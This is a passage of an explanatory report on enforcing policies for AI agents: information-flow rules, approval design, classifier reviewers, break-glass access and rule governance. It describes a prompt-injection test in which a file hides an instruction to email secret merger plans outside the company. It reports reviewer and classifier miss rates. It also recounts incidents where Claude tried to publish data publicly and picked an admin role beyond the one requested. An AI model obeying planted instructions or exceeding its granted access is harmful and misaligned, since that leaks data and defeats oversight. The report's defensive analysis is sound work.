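The rule refuses an action that would send a secret outside the company if untrusted content has influenced the action. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and the secret label spreads in the same way. Both labels therefore follow the data through any number of steps.

FORGE assumes that whatever a model writes depends on every message in its history. An attacker therefore can't evade the rule by having the agent translate or encode the secret, though this would work against a filter that searches outgoing text for card numbers. Because of the same assumption, once the agent has read the supplier's email and the customer's record, the rule blocks all its external messages for the rest of the conversation, even a harmless note that a parcel will be late. Short-lived agents like those in AgentSandbox would reduce this problem, because each would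 start with an empty history.

The retailer couldn't copy the rule unchanged, because it would stop the agent from emailing a customer her own address. Her message is untrusted, her profile is confidential, and she is outside the company. The retailer would have to limit the rule to confidential data about someone other than the recipient.

FORGE treats any fact that nobody has supplied as false, so the flow rule treats a file without a "sensitive" label as harmless and doesn't stop the agent from sending its contents to anyone. A company could reverse this by treating every file as secret unless it has a "public" label. The company separately chooses FORGE's default for actions. Because the flow rule only refuses actions, the company needs to either allow actions by default or write permit rules for everything else the agent does.

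### FORGE's results

FORGE's developers tested the rule on an agent with an email tool and files at four security levels, from unclassified to top secret. In the attack, a user asked for a summary of another company's conflicts of interest. The file on that company contained a planted instruction, disguised as a system update, to email top-secret merger plans to an outside "auditor". In the ordinary task, the agent summarised a quarterly report and emailed it to a colleague. The agent used GPT-4.1-mini, and the developers ran each task five times.

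| Protection | Attacks that leaked the plans | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.3 seconds |
| Flow rule | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 11.1 seconds |
| Clearance rules, top-secret agent | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 7.9 seconds |
| Clearance rules, secret agent | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 7.6 seconds |

The agent kept trying to send the plans, and the flow rule blocked all six attempts. Five runs of one attack on a small model would be weak evidence for a defence that depended on the model's judgment. The flow rule doesn't depend on it, so it would block every such attempt, provided that the files are labelled correctly and FORGE intercepts every route out of the company.

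The clearance rules follow a military design from the 1970s. The agent may read only files at or below its own clearance, and may write only to people whose clearance is at least as high as its own. With top-secret clearance, the agent read the merger plans, but the rules blocked its nine attempts to email them. With secret clearance, it couldn't list top-secret files and never found the plans. The writing rule would be unworkable for customer service, because an agent cleared for confidential records couldn't email a customer with a lower clearance, even about the status of her order. The flow rule is more flexible because it depends on what the agent has read rather than what it is allowed to read.

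A broader flow policy can greatly reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. FORGE's developers tested two policies on AgentDojo, each combined with a defence that repeats the user's request. With that defence alone, the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks and attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time. The broader policy blocked important actions once untrusted content had entered the conversation. It cut attack success to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of its tasks. The other policy checked whether the user had requested each action and where its details came from. Attacks succeeded slightly more often, at 0.9%, but the agent completed 62.5% of its tasks. Neither policy is the same as the rule about secrets in external messages, so these figures don't measure how much that rule would reduce task completion.

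FORGE can also make access depend on an earlier approval. In one test, several agents searched a database of US drug labels for evidence of side effects. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before querying the database, and the approval did not carry over to a new session. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without enforcement and none with it. Enforcement raised the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds, and all 15 answers were still correct. Drug labels are public, but a retailer could use the same kind of rule for customer records.

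### Checking the reply itself

In the AgentDojo tests, FORGE did not check the agent's final reply, and the attacks that still succeeded did so through that reply. The support agent that mentioned "concerns about past refund behavior" to a customer also leaked data through its reply.

FORGE demonstrates one remedy with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can deal with several people for its user. Because OpenClaw uses one shared memory for all of them, something the user mentions in private can appear in its reply when his manager asks about scheduling. FORGE splits the assistant into four agents with separate memories, one each for the user, his manager, his project team and a client. It permits four of the 12 ways in which one agent could question another.

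In the demonstration, the manager's agent asks whether the user, Alex, is free that week. The personal agent's first draft mentions his doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress about a failed pitch. A rule forbids replies that give reasons for his absence. FORGE uses a second language model to judge whether the draft breaks this rule, and rejects it. The personal agent then rewrites the draft using only its text and the objection. It doesn't have the original records at this stage, so it can remove details but has no source for new ones. The second reply gives only the times when Alex is busy or free.

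This enforces a limit by purpose, since the manager needs to know when Alex is available but not why he isn't. However, a language model makes the judgment, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* acknowledges that a cleverly worded reply could get past it. The paper gives no error rate. Another rule in the demonstration, which needs no such judgment, blocks replies to the client's agent about an unreleased product unless the record shows that a vice-president has approved sharing the information. A company can use fixed rules like this for its most sensitive data and use the language model to catch careless phrasing in the rest.

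### What PCI DSS and the GDPR require

PCI DSS requires access-control systems to be set to "deny all" by default (Requirement 7.3.3). According to the accompanying guidance, some systems arrive set to "allow all". The current version, 4.0.1, became the only supported version after 31 December 2024 (PCI Security Standards Council, *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*).

Other requirements restrict what the permit rules may grant. Application accounts must have only the privileges the application needs, and the company must review them periodically. Only people with a legitimate business need may see more of a card number on screen than the last four digits and the opening digits that identify the bank. The PCI Security Standards Council accepts that a customer or a service representative may need to check that they entered a number correctly. The retailer's agent has no such need if customers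 type their numbers into a payment form.

PCI DSS also allows only the responsible administrators to query stored card data directly. Everyone else must go through an application or a fixed procedure. An agent with an employee's login and a general database query tool would probably break this requirement if the tool could reach card data. Application accounts have separate requirements, so the rules may differ if the agent uses one.

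The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), or GDPR, uses the word "default" differently. Article 25(2) requires companies to process by default "only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose". This covers how much data they collect, how they use it, how long they keep it and who can access it. They must also prevent personal data from becoming accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention, as it might if an agent published customers' reviews under their full names.

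In Article 25(2), "default" means the settings that apply unless someone changes them, not a policy engine's decision on unmatched calls. A company can satisfy one sense without the other. If the retailer's engine denies by default but a permit rule gives the agent every customer's full profile to answer delivery questions, the retailer probably breaches the article. With an allow-by-default engine, the retailer might comply if every tool returned only the data needed for its purpose, although each new tool would risk a breach.

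Neither text creates a general duty to deny by default. Requirement 7.3.3 covers access to systems and data within the scope of the card standard, and Article 25(2) covers personal data. A retailer could comply with both and still let its agent issue store credit that no rule covers.

### Applying both sets of tiers

Many tool calls involve both money and data, so they fall into two tiers, one for each. The retailer can rank its treatments from loosest to strictest (run, run under conditions, wait for approval, refuse) and apply whichever tier's treatment is stricter. If both tiers impose conditions, the call has to meet all of them.

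| Tool call | Money tier | Data tier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $120 to the original card | Runs if the order is verified | Runs, using four digits of the card | Runs if the order is verified |
| Refund $30 and send the receipt to an unknown email address | Runs | Waits, because the receipt shows her home address | Waits for approval |
| Refund $620 to the original card | Waits for approval | Runs, using four digits of the card | Waits for approval |
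| Refund $10 each to 300 customers and export their records | Runs, because each refund is below $50 | Refused | Refused |

In Cedar, separate permit rules for amounts and data would give the looser result, as they did with the private bank's trading limits. The $30 refund would match the amount rule, so the receipt would go out. To enforce both limits, the retailer has to put both conditions in one permit rule or write the data limits as forbid rules.

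The stricter result also means more work for staff. If the money tiers send 5% of calls for approval and the data tiers send 4%, staff will receive between 5% and 9% of calls, depending on how many need approval for both reasons.

Some combinations of money and data span two calls. An agent could read another customer's address in one call and copy it into the note on a $30 refund in the next. The limit of one customer per session should prevent the first call. The refund call contains only an amount, a card and some text, so an engine that checks each call separately would apply the money tier and allow it. To apply the data tier as well, the engine would need a record of what the agent had read before it wrote the note.

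## Human approval, emergency exceptions and revising the rules

Under the retailer's two sets of tiers, between 5% and 9% of tool calls need staff approval. This protects the retailer only if staff read the requests and can tell which are harmful. The policy also has to specify what an approval covers, how long it lasts and what happens if nobody answers a request.

### What the reviewer sees

The request "Allow the agent to use the payment system?" gives a reviewer almost nothing to check. OpenAI advises companies to show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For the broken television, the request might read: "Refund $620 to the card used for this order. The customer paid $620 on 3 March and has had no refunds. This refund needs approval because it is over $500."

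The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs or raw data. Reviewers can approve or reject a straightforward action, but it may be more useful to let them edit a complex plan. For high-risk actions, a company can require written reasons.

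The software should build the approval request from the retailer's records, because a summary by the agent could repeat an attacker's false claims. The AI company Anthropic built an automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code, using a classifier, a model that decides which actions to allow and which to block. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set. Human reviewers may be just as easy for an agent to persuade.

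### One action or a whole class

An approval can cover one payment, all payments of a certain kind, or anything the agent does that day. The single-use approval in AWS's example also expires after an hour. The rule counts only completed transfers, so two transfers sent together could use the same approval unless the application marks it as used before sending the money.

Approving a class of actions can be safe if the class has firm limits. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs an authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. The director makes one decision a month instead of one for each employee, and the company knows the largest possible loss in advance.

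Approvals are more dangerous when users can widen them with a click. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands. Many of these rules approved any program in a language such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything. Anthropic's automatic reviewer ignores such broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip its review.

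The technology company Tencent takes a middle course with its coding agent, CodeBuddy. According to IMDA, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can still ask again if a later command looks riskier than the one the user approved, such as one that fetches the same web page but also writes an unexpected file. The retailer could apply the same idea to supplier payments. Approval to pay a supplier's monthly invoice should lapse if the bank details change or the amount doubles.

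### When nobody answers

Suppose the agent asks for approval of the $620 refund at 11 p.m. and nobody is on duty. The policy needs a default for unanswered requests, just as it needs one for calls that no rule covers. IMDA recommends refusing when supervisors are unreachable. Anthropic's automatic reviewer returns control to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and if no user is available, the software ends the run.

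If nobody answers an agent's request to make a payment or disclose customer data, the system should treat the request as refused. If silence counted as approval, a thief could get requests approved by sending them at night or flooding the queue until some expired. When a refund request expires, the agent should tell the customer that nobody has reviewed it yet, because "we have refused your refund" would be false.

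A protective action can be allowed by default when nobody answers the request, even if other actions would be denied. If the agent asks to hold a suspicious $40,000 payment to a supplier and nobody replies before the payment is due, the hold should take effect. Staff can release the money the next morning. If a refund has a legal deadline, the software should pass an unanswered request to a second person in time to meet the deadline.

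A late approval can also cause trouble. If a colleague refunded the television by phone overnight, an approval the next morning would pay the customer twice. The policy engine should check the rules and the order again just before the refund runs.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they seem to push back when they have something substantial to read, though rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wanted the work done differently.

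An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

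Fatigue explains only part of this, since even fresh testers missed about five in six. A miss rate of 86% is well above the roughly two thirds at which review stopped being worthwhile in the retailer's payout example. Citigroup's trader was not unusual in overriding every soft block without scrolling through the 711 warnings.

IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Few rejections and fast responses can be signs of rubber-stamping, but few rejections may also mean the agent rarely makes mistakes.

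The retailer can distinguish the two by copying Anthropic's method. It can mix fake harmful requests into the queue and make sure they never run. If staff catch 29 fakes in a row, the retailer can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 10% of requests like these. The fakes have to resemble real fraud, because staff who catch a $4,000 refund on a $40 order may still miss a stolen account.

### An automatic reviewer

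Anthropic also ran its classifier on the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, and the classifier blocked 937. The human testers had approved 800 of those, and they rejected only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, so adding human reviewers to the classifier would have made almost no difference.

The classifier did less well on some other tests. Anthropic tested an earlier version on real cases from its staff's work and on invented attempts to leak data.

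| What the classifier reviewed | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment (later version) | 1,053 | Allowed 11% |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

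Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks, such as a model that reviews actions and recommends passing some to a human. It advises companies never to rely on an advisory check alone to stop an action that must not happen automatically. The retailer could use a classifier to choose which refunds staff should review first, but its $5,000 ceiling should remain a forbid rule.

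### From coding to payments

These results show that people can approve harmful actions when they receive frequent approval requests, but the size of the effect may differ for payments. The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment on code that wasn't theirs, and they faced no consequences for approving a dangerous command. A finance employee has more at stake and reviews an amount, a recipient and an order, which are easier to check than a long shell command.

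Other differences make payments harder to oversee than programming. The dangerous commands in the experiment were recognisable from their text, but a thief's request to change a payout account looks the same as the customer's. A programmer also knows what she asked her agent to do, while the retailer's staff have only the agent's records of what a customer wanted. A payment to a thief is also harder to undo than many software edits.

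The classifier would face the same problem. It judges whether the user authorised an action, and a thief with a customer's password counts as the user. Its error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect stolen accounts.

Anthropic also compared real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not come from the classifier alone. Anthropic has a product to promote, though it advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

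### Break-glass access in Norwegian hospitals

Break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, lets a person do something that the policy normally blocks. The system permits the action immediately and records it, and someone checks afterwards whether it was justified. Unlike Povey's optimistic access control, break-glass access also permits irreversible actions, such as reading a patient's record.

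Most electronic health-record systems have an emergency override, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*. The 2009 doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, and that in a crisis the need for information outweighs privacy.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, used access logs from hospitals in central Norway to study how staff used one of these overrides. Each user began with a basic set of permissions and could temporarily extend them. In one month, staff used the override to open the records of about 54% of 99,352 patients. Of the 12,258 users, 43% used it at least once. Together they used it more than 295,000 times, an average of about 56 times each.

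Rostad and Edsberg concluded that these uses were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions, and that nobody could realistically audit the log. At one minute per entry, an audit would take about 4,900 hours, or a month's work for 30 people. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, which simulated a large hospital, found that checking even a few percent of such entries would be a very large job. Yet *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, guidance for Norway's health sector, requires organisations to follow up every use as a departure from normal procedure.

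Most of the staff probably needed the information, and the ordinary permissions didn't match their work. The figures don't show that they misused the records. When thousands of people override a deny-by-default policy every month, it is in practice close to allow-by-default with a log. The 2009 thesis recommends basing permissions on the process of care instead. For example, a hospital might give a nurse access when a patient arrives on her ward. Similarly, the retailer lets its agent read an address when there is an open return.

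### Whether an agent should hold an override

An agent that can override its own restrictions could respond to an emergency when nobody is on duty. But if the company can describe the emergency in advance, it can write an ordinary rule permitting the response, as a bank can for freezing stolen cards. An override helps only in emergencies that nobody could have described in advance, where the company has the least reason to trust the agent's judgment.

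Incidents at Anthropic suggest that an agent might treat routine obstacles as emergencies. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another case, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A classifier blocked both actions. If Claude had been able to override the classifier, it might have done so to finish the task.

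An attacker could also invent an emergency. Fraudsters already tell bank customers that their accounts are under attack and they must move their money to a "safe" account. The same story in an email could persuade an agent to use its emergency exception, potentially thousands of times before anyone checked the log.

The retailer should therefore give the override to on-call staff and let the agent only request it. Each use should cover one case, expire within minutes and alert a second person. In Cedar, the retailer could write a permit rule that matches only when a current emergency authorisation exists. That rule would override a default refusal but not a forbid rule, so even a mistaken override couldn't get past a rule that forbids exporting the customer database. Similarly, the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode never approves sending secrets outside, and a user who wants to send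 them has to leave that mode or run the command herself.

### Running a policy in log-only mode

Frequent overrides and approvals show where the rules don't fit the work. A company can find many of these problems earlier by running a new policy in log-only mode before enforcing it. Any existing policy should stay in force during the trial.

Suppose the retailer tests a new deny-by-default policy for four weeks without enforcing it. The agent makes 20,000 calls, and the policy would have refused 412 of them.

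| Calls the new policy would have refused | Number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Checking stock before an exchange | 290 | Permit this one tool |
| Refunding exactly $500 | 85 | Correct "less than" to "at most" |
| Changing a payout account | 36 | Require approval |
| Exporting customer records | 1 | Keep refusing it, and find out why the agent tried |

The permit for stock checks should cover only that tool, because a wildcard for every tool that reads data would also permit the export.

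The log can't show how the agent would respond to a refusal, because in log-only mode the calls that the policy would refuse still run. Once the retailer enforces the policy, the agent might split a refused refund into smaller ones. Replaying old conversations has the same weakness, although it did expose the reversed billing rule in the NOMOS tests. After log-only mode, the retailer should therefore enforce the policy for a small share of customers before extending it to everyone.

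A list of refusals also leaves out calls that the policy wrongly allowed, so staff need to check some of the allowed calls. The automation company Dayos does this with its own IT agent, according to IMDA. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. Dayos lets the agent act alone only when the action is reversible, so the company can correct the mistakes the reviewer finds.

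Removing unused permissions is harder than adding missing ones, because nobody complains about a permission that is too broad. The retailer could list every permit rule that has matched no calls for 90 days and, before deleting those rules, send any calls under them to staff for approval. It should exempt rules for seasonal work and protective actions. A rule that lets a bank's agent cancel a leaked key may go unused for years, but the bank will still need it when a key leaks.

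### Permissions learned from past behaviour

If a company automates these revisions by permitting whatever its agent did in the past, the new rules may permit actions that should have been blocked. For example, if a thief changed 12 payout accounts last year and nobody noticed, a program that learns from the log will treat those changes as normal work.

Reviewers are also likely to make the opposite mistake and conclude from the log that nobody wants a useful service. The agent never completes actions that a strict policy refuses, and customers who expect a refusal stop asking. The log also won't include emergencies, such as stolen cards, if none occurred during the quarter it covers.

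Past approvals can be weak evidence that an action is safe, even though a person looked at each request. Suppose reviewers approve 97% of safe requests and 86% of harmful ones, and 1% of all requests are harmful. About 0.9% of the approved requests would then be harmful, which is barely lower than the rate among all requests. If a program permitted any action with 50 past approvals, its decisions would mostly reflect how often staff click "approve".

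The retailer can reduce these biases by learning from cases with known outcomes, such as refunds that went 90 days without a dispute and refused requests that staff have followed up. A program can then propose permit rules, and a person who understands the work should decide whether to adopt them.

### Who may change the rules

The person inconvenienced by a refusal is often the one who wants to loosen the rule. A support manager with a long queue might raise the refund threshold from $500 to $2,000, even though the finance department would bear the losses. The retailer therefore needs to decide in advance who may change each rule.

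IMDA suggests that senior leaders decide what the company may use agents for and limit the agents' access to data. Product teams would build and test the agents, and security teams would set the minimum safeguards. Users could set stricter limits for their own agents, but as a rule of thumb they shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that the framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

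IMDA also recommends matching the review to the risk of the change. Minor changes, such as small edits to a prompt, can have a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. A new model can require a review even if the rules stay the same, because it may use the same permissions differently.

OpenAI adds that tools can change without any decision by the company. An update may let a read-only connection change data, and the company should block the new action until the tool's owner has reviewed it. Before a company expands an agent's access or autonomy, its security team should know what extra authority the agent will get, confirm that someone has approved it, and check that monitoring and recovery still work. OpenAI prefers temporary grants to permanent ones.

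For the retailer, these recommendations could lead to the following division.

| Change | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Switch off a tool or lower a refund limit in an emergency | Any member of staff on duty |
| Add a narrow permit for a reversible action | The tool's owner, with one reviewer |
| Raise a refund limit or permit a new kind of payment | Finance and security together |
| Remove a forbid rule on exports | A senior leader, after a new risk assessment |
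| Change any of its own rules | Never the agent |

Tightening the rules should be easier than loosening them, because staff may have to stop a thief within minutes. But tightening can also do harm, for instance if someone switches off the tool that freezes stolen cards. An emergency restriction should therefore trigger an immediate alert to the tool's owner and expire after a day unless the owner renews it.

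It isn't always clear from the wording of a change whether it tightens or loosens the policy, as the rule about dinars showed. Before approving a change, the retailer can use a solver like the one for Cedar to check whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones deny.
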